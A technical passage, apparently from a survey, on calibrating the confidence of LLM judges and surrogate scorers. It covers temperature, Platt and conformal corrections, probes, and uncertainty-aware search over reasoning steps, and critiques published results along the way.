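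A search can also use the same distribution to calculate the chance and expected size of an improvement. If the ratings were real results and the best so far were 4, this candidate would have a mean below 4 but a 40% chance of improvement and an expected improvement of 0.4. A candidate certain to score 4 would have an expected improvement of zero.

Lukasik and colleagues tested the idea on 1,500 examples from each of two datasets, with three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model. They drew 16 answers per example, gave more weight to the more probable ones, and took the mean or the median. When the models rated the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5, the mean had 3% to 5% less error than greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step. For star ratings, the median had 1% to 5% less error than greedy decoding. The gain was smallest for the largest model.

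Rankings improved more. On a measure where 1 means a perfect order, the largest model rose from 0.905 to 0.961 on sentence similarity and the smallest from 0.797 to 0.889. The mean probably helps because it separates many examples that greedy decoding scores the same, and a search has to separate candidates to choose between them.

Sampling also avoids the problem of scores that take several tokens. The alternative is to choose a list of possible scores and compute the probability of each as a whole string. Lukasik and colleagues tried this with 11 evenly spaced values on three FLAN-T5 models. It had higher error than sampling on all three models and was worse than greedy decoding on the largest.

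Better ways of summarizing a model's possible scores can't fully correct for training with a different goal. When the right answer is 9, ordinary training gives no more credit for a score of 8 than for a score of 1. *TRACT* (2025) notes that the expected score of a model fine-tuned this way can still have high error, and describes later work that trains the model with a squared-error penalty on its expected score. *RELISH* (2026) describes adding a small network that predicts the number from the model's internal state without generating text. Both methods need labelled data and access to the model's weights.

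### Using a judge's whole distribution

The most thorough comparison for LLM judges is *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025). GPT-4o and three small open models judged pairs of responses from RewardBench and MT-Bench, rating the responses in some runs and picking the better one in others. The mean of the judgment distribution was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons.

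When the models rated each response separately from 1 to 9 without written reasoning, using the mean rating instead of the most likely one raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. Almost all of the gain came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely ratings tied on 17% of pairs, and the right response had the higher mean in 72% of those. A tie counted as half right, so breaking them added about 3.7 of the 4 points. The same calculation for Llama gives 6.7 of its 7.1 points.

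A finer scale was no substitute for averaging over possible scores. With ratings from 1 to 99, the mode still tied on 20% of pairs for GPT-4o and 24% for Llama, presumably because the judges mostly gave the same few scores, as GPT-5 did in Landesberg's test.

The probabilities also help with order effects. A judge asked to compare two responses may prefer whichever comes first, so researchers usually ask twice with the order swapped. If they keep only the verdict from each run, opposite verdicts cancel and leave a tie. Adding the probabilities from both runs before choosing a winner takes into account which preference was stronger. This raised Llama's accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1% when it chose between "better", "equal" and "worse". Averaging probabilities over an ensemble of prompts, instead of taking a vote on their verdicts, may help for the same reason.

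Wang and colleagues also tried lowering a response's score when its distribution had a long tail of bad ratings, which raised accuracy on RewardBench by about half a point. In a search, this penalty would work against the upper confidence bound, which adds a bonus for uncertainty.

When token probabilities are available, using the expected score also requires fewer calls. It removes the sampling term from the error formula, so in the earlier example a single call has an error variance of 13, slightly lower than that of an average of twelve sampled answers to the same prompt. Three prompts with one call each have an error variance of 7, compared with 7.3 for three prompts sampled four times each.

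### Hidden probabilities and written reasoning

If the service hides token probabilities, the average of repeated answers estimates the expected score. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) requests eight answers per response and picks the response with the highest mean. Eight answers give only a rough estimate, so for the two candidates with expected scores of 7.8 and 8.2, choosing the higher average would pick the wrong one about one time in seven, with ties broken at random.

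When a judge writes out its reasoning before the score, its token probabilities move close to 1, as described earlier. Wang and colleagues measured the effect. The standard deviation of GPT-4o's ratings on RewardBench fell from 0.103 without reasoning to 0.039 with it, on a scale of 0 to 1. When the judges gave ratings and the researchers used the mean, the judges were more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. For example, Llama's accuracy with separate ratings was 79.3% without reasoning and 72.7% with it.

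Reasoning often improved small models' accuracy when they had to name the better response without rating either one. Llama's accuracy on this task fell from 74.2% to 68.6% when the reasoning was removed. The study used brief explanations and models from 2024 or earlier, so it is weak evidence about current models that reason at length. Reasoning may also help more with predicting a training result than with judging a response.

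A builder who wants to keep the reasoning can sample several complete answers and average their scores. If $\rho$ stands for a piece of reasoning and $x$ for the prompt, the probability of a score $y$ is

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_\rho P(\rho \mid x)\,P(y \mid \rho, x).$$

Token probabilities after one piece of reasoning give only a single term, $P(y \mid \rho, x)$. Sampling new reasoning each time estimates the whole sum but uses many more tokens per score. Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

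Averaging several samples makes the scores more repeatable. Yagubyan measured the repeatability of two judges' scores, where 1 means no noise, and found 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini. By the standard formula for averages, averaging eight repeats would raise these to 0.96 and 0.92. It would not reduce the prompt error or the shared error.

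## Correcting confidence with temperature scaling and related methods

Averaging makes a score steadier, but its uncertainty estimate can still be wrong. A builder can correct that estimate using candidates with known results, without changing the model or the prompt. The simplest corrections have only one or two adjustable numbers. They can make a surrogate less overconfident, but they add no information about individual candidates.

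### Temperature scaling

The best-known correction comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, who found that the image classifiers of the time were more accurate than those of a decade earlier but also more overconfident. Temperature scaling divides all the logits $z_k$ by the same positive number $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

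A program chooses $T$ by trying different values on labelled cases and keeping the one with the highest log-likelihood, or equivalently the lowest log loss. This takes a fraction of a second.

Temperature scaling uses the same formula as the sampling temperature, but at a different stage. The operator sets the sampling temperature before the model writes, and it affects which answers come out. In temperature scaling, the program fits $T$ to real results and applies it to probabilities that the model has already produced, so the text stays the same. If the service returns the probabilities of all the options, the program doesn't need the logits, because it can raise each probability to the power $1/T$ and divide each result by their total. The same arithmetic works on a confidence that the model writes as a number.

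Suppose a surrogate compares configurations A and B and assigns 95% confidence to A being better, which is odds of 19 to 1. Temperature scaling with $T = 2$ reduces the odds to $\sqrt{19} \approx 4.4$ to 1, or 81% confidence. If the search tests only comparisons at or below 90% confidence, it now has to test this one. Scaling doesn't change the order of these confidences, so a rule that tests the least confident tenth of comparisons would pick the same ones as before.

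With two options, no value of $T$ can move a confidence across 50%. GPT-5's token probabilities in Landesberg's test averaged 98% where the real rate was 61%, and a $T$ of about 8.7 would lower 98% to 61%. But where GPT-5's stated confidence was 69% and the real rate was 46%, even an infinite $T$ would only lower the confidence to 50%. GPT-4o on JudgeBench was right half the time at almost 90% confidence, so it would need a nearly infinite $T$. All its confidences would then be close to 50%, which would be calibrated but wouldn't help choose between the options.

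Temperature scaling worked well on the classifiers that Guo and colleagues tested. It reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% for a network that sorted images into 100 classes, and from 8.0% to 4.1% for a classifier of news articles. A much more flexible correction, with about 10,000 adjustable numbers, raised the image network's ECE to 25.5% because it overfitted the 5,000 labelled images used to fit it. Overfitting is a greater risk in a search with only 30 training runs, so there is even more reason to keep the correction simple.

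### Scaling the error bars of numeric predictions

For a predicted accuracy, the equivalent correction multiplies every $\sigma$ by a constant $c$. Replacing $\sigma$ with $c\sigma$ in the log predictive density leaves two terms that depend on $c$:

$$-\ln c - \frac{1}{2c^2}\cdot\text{average of } z_i^2.$$

This is highest when $c^2$ equals the average of the squared standardized errors. The five errors from the audit example were 0.5, −2, 3, −1 and 2.5. Their squares average 4.1, so $c = \sqrt{4.1} \approx 2.0$ and every $\sigma$ should double. If the errors follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for $c$ runs from 1.3 to 5.0. With 20 errors of the same typical size, it would run from 1.5 to 2.9.

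With an upper confidence bound, this is the same as doubling $\kappa$, so a builder should do only one. Doing both would quadruple the uncertainty bonus.

A single multiplier can't correct errors that differ between candidates. In the first section's example, $\sigma$ was right for the familiar configuration A and three times too small for the unusual configuration B. Doubling both values of $\sigma$ makes the upper confidence bound higher for B, the correct choice, at 93.0 against 92.5. Expected improvement is still higher for A, at 0.70 against 0.40. Separate multipliers for familiar and unfamiliar configurations would solve this, but each would have to be estimated from fewer results.

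### When the correction changes the ranking

Temperature scaling can change the order of candidates when the search ranks them by expected score. Suppose a judge rates candidates from 1 to 5. It gives candidate A a 3 with 100% probability, and candidate B a 4 with 70% probability and a 1 with 30%. B's expected score is 3.1, so B ranks above A. At $T = 2$, B's probabilities become 60% and 40%, and its expected score falls to about 2.8, below A's unchanged score of 3. The order switches at a $T$ of about 1.22, so even a mild correction could decide which of the two the search tests.

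Either ranking could be the better one. If the judge is overconfident, a 4 is less likely than the judge's probability implies, and the new order is more accurate. But a $T$ fitted on a handful of cases is uncertain, and here that uncertainty affects the ranking as well as the error bars. Anyone who uses expected scores should therefore measure recovery before and after the correction.

### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

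Platt scaling adds a second adjustable number. If $z$ is the logit of the stated probability, the corrected probability is

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}.$$

With $b = 0$ this is temperature scaling, where $a = 1/T$. The shift $b$ corrects a bias towards one answer. Suppose a surrogate typically gives candidates a 20% chance of being better than the best result so far, when half of them are. Temperature scaling can raise the 20% towards 50% only by shrinking the differences between candidates. Platt scaling with $a = 1$ and $b = 1.39$ turns 20% into 50%, 10% into 31% and 40% into 73%, which keeps the candidates' probabilities well separated.

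The right shift $b$ also depends on how often candidates succeed. If half are improvements early in a search and only one in ten later, the right $b$ can fall by about 2.2. A shift fitted in the early rounds would make later predictions far too optimistic.

Isotonic regression fits a step function to the observed outcomes as closely as possible, without assuming a formula beyond the rule that the function never decreases as the stated confidence rises. If four predictions have confidences of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and the first and third are wrong, the fitted values are 0%, 50%, 50% and 100%. The middle two candidates now tie, and the other two values express complete certainty based on one case each. Isotonic regression therefore needs far more labelled cases than a short search provides. Even with 5,000 images, it left an ECE of 5.0% on the network where temperature scaling reached 1.3%.

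### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction produces intervals with a coverage guarantee and doesn't need the errors to follow a bell curve. For a surrogate that gives $\mu$ and $\sigma$, the basic version works as follows:

1. Take $n$ candidates with known results that played no part in fitting the surrogate, and compute $|y_i-\mu_i|/\sigma_i$ for each.
2. Sort these values and take number $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ from the bottom, where $\alpha$ is the permitted share of misses and the brackets mean rounding up. Call it $q$.
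3. Give each new candidate the interval $\mu \pm q\sigma$.

The guarantee holds because, if the new candidate is like the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any place in the order of all $n+1$ errors. With the five errors above, the sorted sizes are 0.5, 1, 2, 2.5 and 3. For 80% coverage, $6 \times 0.8 = 4.8$ rounds up to 5, so $q$ is the fifth value, 3. A sixth error has a 5 in 6 chance of not being the largest, so the interval $\mu \pm 3\sigma$ has 83% coverage. For 90% coverage, $6 \times 0.9 = 5.4$ rounds up to 6, but there are only five errors, so the interval is infinitely wide. A finite interval needs at least 9 results for 90% coverage and 19 for 95%.

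Many versions leave out $\sigma$ and use the absolute error $|y_i-\mu_i|$. All intervals then have the same width, so an upper confidence bound built from them ranks candidates exactly as $\mu$ does. Even if coverage is perfect, the intervals give the search no guidance about where to explore.

### Conformal intervals for LLM ratings

Conformal methods have been tested on language models that give ratings, but only on judges outside any search. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared nine methods with three judges. The judges rated summaries and reasoning, mostly on a scale of 1 to 5, and human ratings served as the correct answers. The methods used the logits of the possible ratings, so each item needed only one judge call. Each dataset was randomly split 30 times, with half used for calibration and half for testing. The table gives results for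 GPT-4o mini with a target of 90%.

| Method | Summary coherence, width | Coverage | Reasoning (CosmosQA), width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQR | 2.87 | 93.2% | 3.53 | 95.3% |
| R2CCP | 2.62 | 89.6% | 2.96 | 85.9% |
| CHR | 2.41 | 83.0% | 2.54 | 73.1% |

Intervals on this scale can be at most 4 wide, so the ones that reached the target on reasoning excluded very little. Sheng and colleagues suggest that coverage fell short on the reasoning tasks because these had only about 200 examples each, and coverage did rise with more calibration data. But the counting argument also holds for small samples, at least on average over many splits. One possible cause is that the methods also train a predictor, and if they train and calibrate it on the same cases, the intervals come out too narrow. Moving the ends of the intervals to nearby valid ratings helped a lot, in one case raising coverage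 from 86.0% to 95.5% while the average width stayed at 1.91.

The researchers also tried the midpoint of the interval as a corrected score. For GPT-4o mini's fluency ratings, this reduced the mean squared error from 3.91 to 0.44. The rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.22 to 0.33, but the expected score had already reached 0.32. Most of the improvement in error therefore came from moving the ratings to the right part of the scale, which doesn't help a search that only ranks candidates. On coherence, the midpoint improved the correlation over the expected score for two of the three judges, from 0.60 to 0.66 and from 0.54 to 0.60. These corrections were learned from about 800 labelled summaries.

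Intervals can also achieve good coverage by excluding almost nothing. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges rate 240 summaries on four criteria, and coverage met the 90% target in all 16 combinations of judge and criterion. The sets of plausible ratings contained about 3.0 of the five ratings for relevance, 3.9 for coherence and 4.9 for fluency and consistency. Intervals were also wide for the vision-language judge in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026). The best of eight methods reached 90.0% coverage with a width of 3.05, and three others gave intervals close to the full range.

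Gupta and Kumar recommend using the size of the set of possible ratings to decide which ratings need a human check, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. They used one fixed error limit for each judge and criterion, so within each pair, set size depends only on how close the rating is to an end of the scale. With a limit of 2, a rating of 3 always gives five possible ratings and a rating of 5 always gives three. Set size had a correlation of 0.58 with the judge's actual error across all the data, but between −0.01 and 0.34 within single criteria. The higher overall correlation mostly reflects that some criteria are harder than others.

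Combining several judges' intervals might produce a better one. Liu (2026), in *Robust Conformal Consensus*, takes a weighted average of the intervals' endpoints, then widens the result with a second calibration step, which should restore the coverage guarantee. The published figures don't show that this works. On CosmosQA with CHR, the three judges' coverage was 73.1%, 76.5% and 72.7%, and the combined coverage was 74.0%, close to their average. An effective second calibration step would have raised it to about 90%. The single-judge figures are also identical to those of Sheng and colleagues, although Liu describes a different data split.

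A shortlist is a more natural output for a search. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) describes a method that first finds a small set of responses that, with high probability, contains the one people prefer. It then picks one response if a statistical test supports the choice, and otherwise abstains or passes the decision on. In a tuning search, passing the decision on would mean training with every configuration on the shortlist.

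### Why a search breaks the assumption

All these corrections assume that future cases resemble the labelled ones. Guo and colleagues state this assumption for their methods, and the counting argument behind conformal prediction relies on it. Search violates the assumption in several ways.

As the search moves to new regions, a $T$ or $c$ fitted on ordinary learning rates may be too small for unusual ones, where the surrogate has less evidence. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), which studies image classifiers, cites an earlier comparison in which both accuracy and calibration got worse when the data changed.

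The search also picks extreme scores. In the earlier example of 16 candidates whose true values and scoring errors have the same spread, intervals of ±1.28 error standard deviations around the scores contain the true value for 80% of the pool. For the candidate with the highest score, they contain it only about 52% of the time, because that candidate's error is usually positive. Fixing this requires correcting $\mu$ as well as $\sigma$, for example by regressing real results on predictions and using the fitted line. In the bell-curve model, intervals around these shrunken predictions keep their 80% coverage even for the winner, because the coverage holds at every score and not just on average. In practice, few labelled cases have scores as high as the winner's, so the correction is least certain for the candidates the search selects.

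Past results also determine which candidates come next. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) calls this dependence feedback covariate shift and extends conformal prediction to handle it for any regression model. The method assumes that the relation between a design and its result stays the same while the choice of designs changes, which is reasonable for a protein or a training run. With an LLM surrogate, each new result also lengthens the prompt, which changes the scorer that the correction was meant for.

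### Carrying a correction over to another task

The September 2026 audit by Afrin and Shihab, mentioned earlier, also tested how well a correction fitted on one task works on another. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and stated the probability that the model's answer was correct. The eight tasks included mathematics, code and summaries, with 40 answers each. The researchers fitted a correction on 24 answers from one task, tested it on 24 from a new task, and compared it with a correction fitted on 16 separate answers from the new task. They repeated this for 13 judges, with a second set of answers for eight of them, which gave 1,176 transfers.

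The main results cover 448 transfers with eight small judges. A transfer counts as harmful if the correction worsened the Brier score on the new task.

| Correction | Fitted on | Change in Brier score | Harmful transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | One other task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt | One other task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic | One other task | −0.078 | 33% |
| Temperature | Seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
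| Temperature | New task, 16 answers | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt | New task, 16 answers | −0.136 | 12% |

A correction fitted on sixteen labels from the right task did slightly better than one fitted on about 170 labels from other tasks. The difference is small compared with the statistical uncertainty, since the 95% confidence interval for the 9% runs from 0% to 24%. But the same correction also did best on the second set of answers, with 5% harmful transfers, compared with 24% for Platt scaling fitted on another task.

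Platt scaling probably transferred badly because its shift reflects the success rate of the task it was fitted on. In a fifth of the fits, the slope $a$ was close to zero, so the corrected probability was nearly the same for every answer. Afrin and Shihab attribute this to tasks on which almost all or almost none of the answers were correct. A search that used such a correction would lose its ranking of candidates.

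The best correction lowered the eight judges' average Brier score from 0.414 to about 0.243, barely better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters started at 0.299. Platt scaling fitted on another task made their Brier scores worse in 55% of transfers, while fitting it on the new task lowered them to about 0.18. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same pattern, but one judge and 56 transfers are only weak evidence that corrections fitted on another task do more harm to judges that start with better scores.

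A better Brier score doesn't guarantee better decisions. In one test that accepted answers with at least 50% confidence, Platt scaling fitted on the other tasks cut the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37%, and the average loss from the decisions went up. Anyone who corrects the confidence therefore has to set the threshold again.

The audit also tested reusing old labels by giving more weight to cases that resembled the new task. This improved the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256 in an artificial test where the old and new cases overlapped. It changed nothing on the real tasks, because the old and new texts had almost nothing in common, so no old case could represent a new one. The same limit applies when a search enters a region where it has no earlier results.

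The study has only 40 answers per task, all in English, and its judges had a reference answer, which a surrogate lacks. The corrections covered only right-or-wrong outcomes, so nobody has run the equivalent test for the multiplier $c$ on predicted accuracies.

### Reading confidence from inside the model

A different approach estimates confidence from the model's internal activations rather than from its output. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) did this with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations in one layer. The judge reasons, expresses its uncertainty in words and gives a verdict. The probe then uses the activations at the last token to predict the probability that the verdict is right. The researchers chose the weights that minimise the Brier score, and a middle layer worked best. Their labelled data came from a collection of about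 22,900 pairs of responses.

They compared the probe with the judge's stated confidence and with its agreement across ten answers. The table shows the ECE in percentage points for two of the eight judges. The probe was trained on pairs from the first collection but on none from JudgeBench or RewardBench.

| Judge and test | Stated | Ten answers | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, pairs with a correct answer | 13.1 | 20.8 | 2.5 |
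| Llama 70B, JudgeBench | 14.5 | 24.3 | 7.7 |
| Llama 70B, RewardBench | 4.5 | 5.2 | 6.7 |
| Qwen 32B, pairs with a correct answer | 10.8 | 14.5 | 2.8 |
| Qwen 32B, JudgeBench | 10.7 | 27.6 | 5.9 |
| Qwen 32B, RewardBench | 2.7 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

The probe was much better calibrated on the first two tests but worse on RewardBench. Radharapu and colleagues explain that RewardBench is easier, so high stated confidence happened to be justified there, while the probe was too cautious. The probe had learned how often verdicts were right on harder material, so it has the same weakness as the other corrections.

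The comparison favours the probe, because it learned from thousands of labelled verdicts while the stated confidence was not corrected. Temperature scaling with the same labels might have closed much of the gap. Results on JudgeBench give some support for this, because nearly all of the probe's gain for Llama 70B and Qwen 32B was in calibration and very little was in separating right verdicts from wrong ones. The chance that a right verdict got more confidence than a wrong one was 58.1% with the probe and 58.0% with stated confidence for Llama 70B, and 71.2% and 69.2% for Qwen 32B.

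The probe uses about a tenth of the compute of generating ten answers, but no less than asking the model to state its confidence, which also takes one call. It needs access to the model's activations, which most commercial services don't provide, and may need retraining whenever the model changes. A search with 30 results provides too little data to train thousands of weights, so a probe makes sense only for a builder with a large archive of finished searches.

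### Refitting during the search

The search's own training runs can keep a correction up to date at no extra cost, as follows:

1. Before each run, save $\mu$, $\sigma$ and any stated probability, and note whether the search picked the configuration for its score or at random.
2. After the run, compute the standardized error $z$ from the uncorrected $\sigma$. Before updating anything, check whether the current correction gave the new result a higher log predictive density than no correction would have.
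3. Update the multiplier with

$$c^2 = \frac{n_0c_0^2 + \sum z_i^2}{n_0+n},$$

where $n$ is the number of results, $c_0$ is a starting value and $n_0$ says how many results the starting value is worth.

4. Use only the latest 10 to 20 results once there are enough of them, because the candidates and the prompt keep changing.
5. Spend about one run in five on a random configuration from the current pool, and compare its errors with those of the search's own picks.
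6. Start again if the model version, the wording of the prompt or the sampling temperature changes.

The starting value $c_0$ keeps a few early errors from having too much influence on $c$. With $c_0 = 1$ and $n_0 = 5$, the five errors in the example give $c = \sqrt{25.5/10} \approx 1.6$ instead of 2.0. A finished job on a similar dataset can provide a better $c_0$, and using its labels this way is safer than copying its whole correction.

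If results fall short of predictions mainly for configurations the search picked for their scores, the cause is probably the winner's curse, and the builder should shrink $\mu$. Widening $\sigma$ instead would make the search explore more without removing the bias.

The builder can collect more prediction errors without any new training. For each tested configuration, the program removes its result from the prompt, has the surrogate predict it, and compares the prediction with the real value. This takes one query per past run, or ten if $\sigma$ comes from ten answers, and all the errors come from the current prompt. They tend to be smaller than the errors on new configurations, because searches often test similar configurations, whose results remain in the prompt.

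If a search tests only the pairs on which the surrogate's confidence is below 90%, the results can't show how often the surrogate is wrong above 90%, where mistakes go unnoticed because its answers are accepted without a test. Running a real test on a random tenth of the accepted comparisons provides the missing data. With so few labels, temperature scaling is safer than Platt scaling, which can wait until there are enough results to show that the surrogate consistently favours one answer.

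## Deciding which candidates to keep and which to test

Better uncertainty estimates help a search only if they change what it does next. The search can drop some candidates while a model is still writing them, and it must choose which completed candidates get a real evaluation. Uncertainty-aware decoding uses both the scorer's predictions and their spread to decide which unfinished candidates to continue.

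### Scoring unfinished solutions

Most of the evidence comes from maths problems, which language models solve step by step. In step-level beam search, the model writes several possible next steps for each unfinished solution. A value model scores each extended solution, and the program keeps the few with the highest scores and repeats the process. The value model is a language model with an extra output, trained to predict whether a partial solution will lead to a correct answer.

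If the value model scores a good partial solution too low, the search drops it and never completes it. *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) measured this effect with Mistral 7B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The table shows the share of problems for which at least one finished solution was correct.

| Method | 1 solution | 8 solutions | 16 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
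| Independent solutions, no search | 52.9% | 84.7% | 90.8% |
| Search with an ordinary value model | 75.4% | 84.0% | 85.8% |
| Search with uncertainty | 67.8% | 87.5% | 90.5% |

An ordinary value model helped a lot when the search produced one solution, but when the search produced 16, the results were worse than with no search. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the value model's unreliable scores on partial solutions unlike those in its training data.

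### A value model with a spread of predictions

Their value model replaces the single prediction with a distribution. The language model turns the problem and the partial solution into a list of numbers $\mathbf{x}$, and the predicted value is

$$v = \mathbf{x}\mathbf{b} + \mathbf{x}(W + W_0)\boldsymbol{\zeta}^{\top}.$$

The first term is the ordinary prediction. In the second, $\boldsymbol{\zeta}$ (zeta) is a list of ten random numbers, $W_0$ is a random matrix that never changes, and training adjusts $W$. The formula works like an ensemble of ten small models that share everything except their last layer. Training pushes all ten towards the same right-or-wrong labels, so $W$ comes to cancel $W_0$ for solutions like those in the training data. For unfamiliar solutions the cancellation is incomplete, so the predictions vary with $\boldsymbol{\zeta}$. If $\boldsymbol{\zeta}$ follows a standard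 normal distribution, $v$ is also normally distributed, with a standard deviation equal to the length of the vector $\mathbf{x}(W+W_0)$. Computing predictions for new draws of $\boldsymbol{\zeta}$ takes almost no compute because $\mathbf{x}$ stays the same.

The search chooses which solutions to continue with a version of Thompson sampling:

1. Draw one $\boldsymbol{\zeta}$ and use it to compute a value for every partial solution.
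2. Keep the solution with the highest value.
3. Draw a new $\boldsymbol{\zeta}$ and repeat until the search has kept enough different solutions.
4. If repeated draws produce only duplicates, fill the remaining places at random.

Suppose one partial solution has a predicted value of 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and another has 0.60 with 0.20. An ordinary search that can keep only one always keeps the first. If the two draws are independent, Thompson sampling keeps the second about 31% of the time. An upper confidence bound with $\kappa = 1$ scores them 0.75 and 0.80, so it always keeps the second.

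Such an upper bound did badly in the experiments, worse even than the ordinary value model. Yu and colleagues explain that it gives priority to extremely uncertain candidates. Another reason may be that this search gets no real results between steps, so continuing an uncertain solution does not correct the value model. In Bayesian optimization, testing an uncertain candidate gives a result that corrects the surrogate. Uncertainty can still help by spreading the places over different solutions, which Thompson sampling does and a fixed ranking may not.

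Randomness alone may therefore have produced some of the gain. Adding the same amount of random noise to every score of an ordinary value model would have tested this, but the published comparisons don't include it. There is some evidence that the model's uncertainty matters. With the new method, the search dropped every correct partial solution in 14% fewer cases when such solutions were rare in the pool, and in 6% fewer when they were more common.

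The search writes eight possible next steps for each solution it keeps, so finishing eight solutions takes about as much writing as 64 independent ones. Just 16 independent solutions reached 90.8%, compared with 87.5% for the uncertainty-aware search with eight. Independent attempts were therefore the better use of compute in this test when a program can check every finished answer. When nothing can check the answers and the search has to return one, the ordinary value model's 75.4% with a single solution is more useful, because 16 independent solutions would still have to be narrowed to one.

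Yu and colleagues also report that using uncertainty helped little on MATH, a harder set of problems on which their value model was poor. Knowing that a score is unreliable isn't enough to identify a good candidate.

### Using calibrated scores to set the number of attempts

A process reward model also scores reasoning steps, and developers often read its score as the chance that the solution will end correctly. Keeping the highest-scoring steps needs only a ranking. Deciding how many attempts to make requires the probability itself. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and attempts are independent, all $n$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. To get at least one success with probability $C$, the search needs

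$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

For a $C = 99\%$ chance of finding at least one correct solution, the search needs 7 attempts when each has a $p = 50\%$ chance of being correct, and 44 when $p$ is 10%. If the scorer estimates $p$ at 50% but the true value is 10%, the search stops after 7 attempts and finds a correct solution only 52% of the time.

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, found that process reward models make this kind of mistake, especially with weak models and hard problems. To correct it, they collected data as follows:

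1. Have a language model write several solutions to each of 500 training problems.
2. Cut each solution off after every step.
3. Have the model finish each partial solution several times, and record the share of correct endings, $\tilde p$.

They then replaced the scorer's last layer with one that predicts three quantiles of $\tilde p$: the 10%, 50% and 90% points. For quantile $\beta$ and prediction $\hat r$, the training loss is

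$$\beta\max(0,\tilde p-\hat r) + (1-\beta)\max(0,\hat r-\tilde p).$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss for an overestimate is nine times the loss for an equally large underestimate, so the loss is lowest when the true value lies below the prediction in only 10% of cases. The search uses this cautious prediction as $p$. If the true value is at least $p$ in 90% of cases, the overall chance of at least one correct solution is at least $0.99 \times 0.9 \approx 89\%$, provided the number of attempts is not capped.

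Calibration improved most on AIME, a set of competition problems harder than the training data. For solutions by R1-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, the ECE fell from 51 to 7 percentage points. On MATH500, whose problems resemble the training data, it fell from 11 to 9. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression helped some weak models but generally failed on AIME. Both methods apply one curve to all scores, while the retrained layer can make different corrections for different problems and steps.

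Park and colleagues then used the scores to set the number of attempts, up to 64. They used the original process reward model to pick the final answer. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Model and test | 1 attempt | 64 attempts | Number set by original scores | Number set by calibrated scores | Average attempts, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, MATH500 | 22.6 | 47.6 | 22.8 | 46.2 | 41 |
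| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH500 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 79.9 | 83.7 | 15 |
| R1-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 75.6 | 86.4 | 75.7 | 85.7 | 20 |
| R1-Qwen-7B, AIME | 14.1 | 26.7 | 14.3 | 18.0 | 62 |

The original scores were so optimistic that the search nearly always stopped after one attempt. This is a severe test of the scores, because the program has to choose the number of attempts before the model has written any steps, and process reward models are trained to score steps. For Qwen2.5 7B, calibrated scores used about a quarter of the 64 attempts per problem and lost 1.7 points of accuracy. Giving every problem 15 attempts might have saved much of that compute without calibration, so the comparison with 64 attempts overstates the benefit of adapting the number to the problem.

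On AIME, using calibrated scores to set the number of attempts saved almost none of the full 64. R1-Qwen-7B solved fewer problems this way than with exactly 64 attempts, while Qwen2.5 7B solved more (18.9% compared with 11.7%). The set has only 60 problems, so these differences amount to a few problems.

In beam search, calibrated scores sometimes reduced compute and raised accuracy at once. When the scores set the number of continuations at each step, R1-Qwen-7B's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 82.8% to 87.4%, and the model generated only 37% as much text as usual. This may be because a smaller pool contains fewer bad steps that the scorer greatly overrates. That would also fit a result from Yu and colleagues, whose ordinary search got worse as they enlarged the pool from 32 to 256 partial solutions.

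The method relies on fast real evaluations. Checking the answer to a maths problem takes almost no time, so Park and colleagues could complete each partial solution many times. In hyperparameter tuning, each completion would require a training run. A builder could take the data from an archive of old runs, for example to decide whether to stop a half-finished run, but could not collect enough within a budget of 30 runs.

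### The decoding method also changes the uncertainty

A decoding method is the rule that turns token probabilities into text. Some methods change the probabilities themselves, which can make uncertainty estimates computed from them unreliable. In *Decoding Uncertainty*, Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025) compared nine methods that give the same output every time, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They tested question answering, summarising, translation and code writing, but not automated search.

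They computed uncertainty in two ways, from the probability of the whole output and from the average spread of the token probabilities. They then discarded outputs from most to least uncertain and measured how fast the average quality of the rest rose. A score of 100 means this order removes the worst outputs first, and a negative score means the more uncertain outputs tended to be better.

Contrastive Search, which avoids repetitive text, scored best on average, and Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that repetition makes models overconfident. It beat greedy decoding in five of six combinations of model and uncertainty measure, but by at most 1.3 points, according to averages recalculated from the individual results. A bad choice of decoding method can lower the score by much more. With the version of Llama 3 8B trained on human preferences, uncertainty from output probabilities scored 24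 under Contrastive Search, 14 under ordinary beam search and −19 under contrastive decoding, a different method that adjusts the model's probabilities using those of a smaller model.

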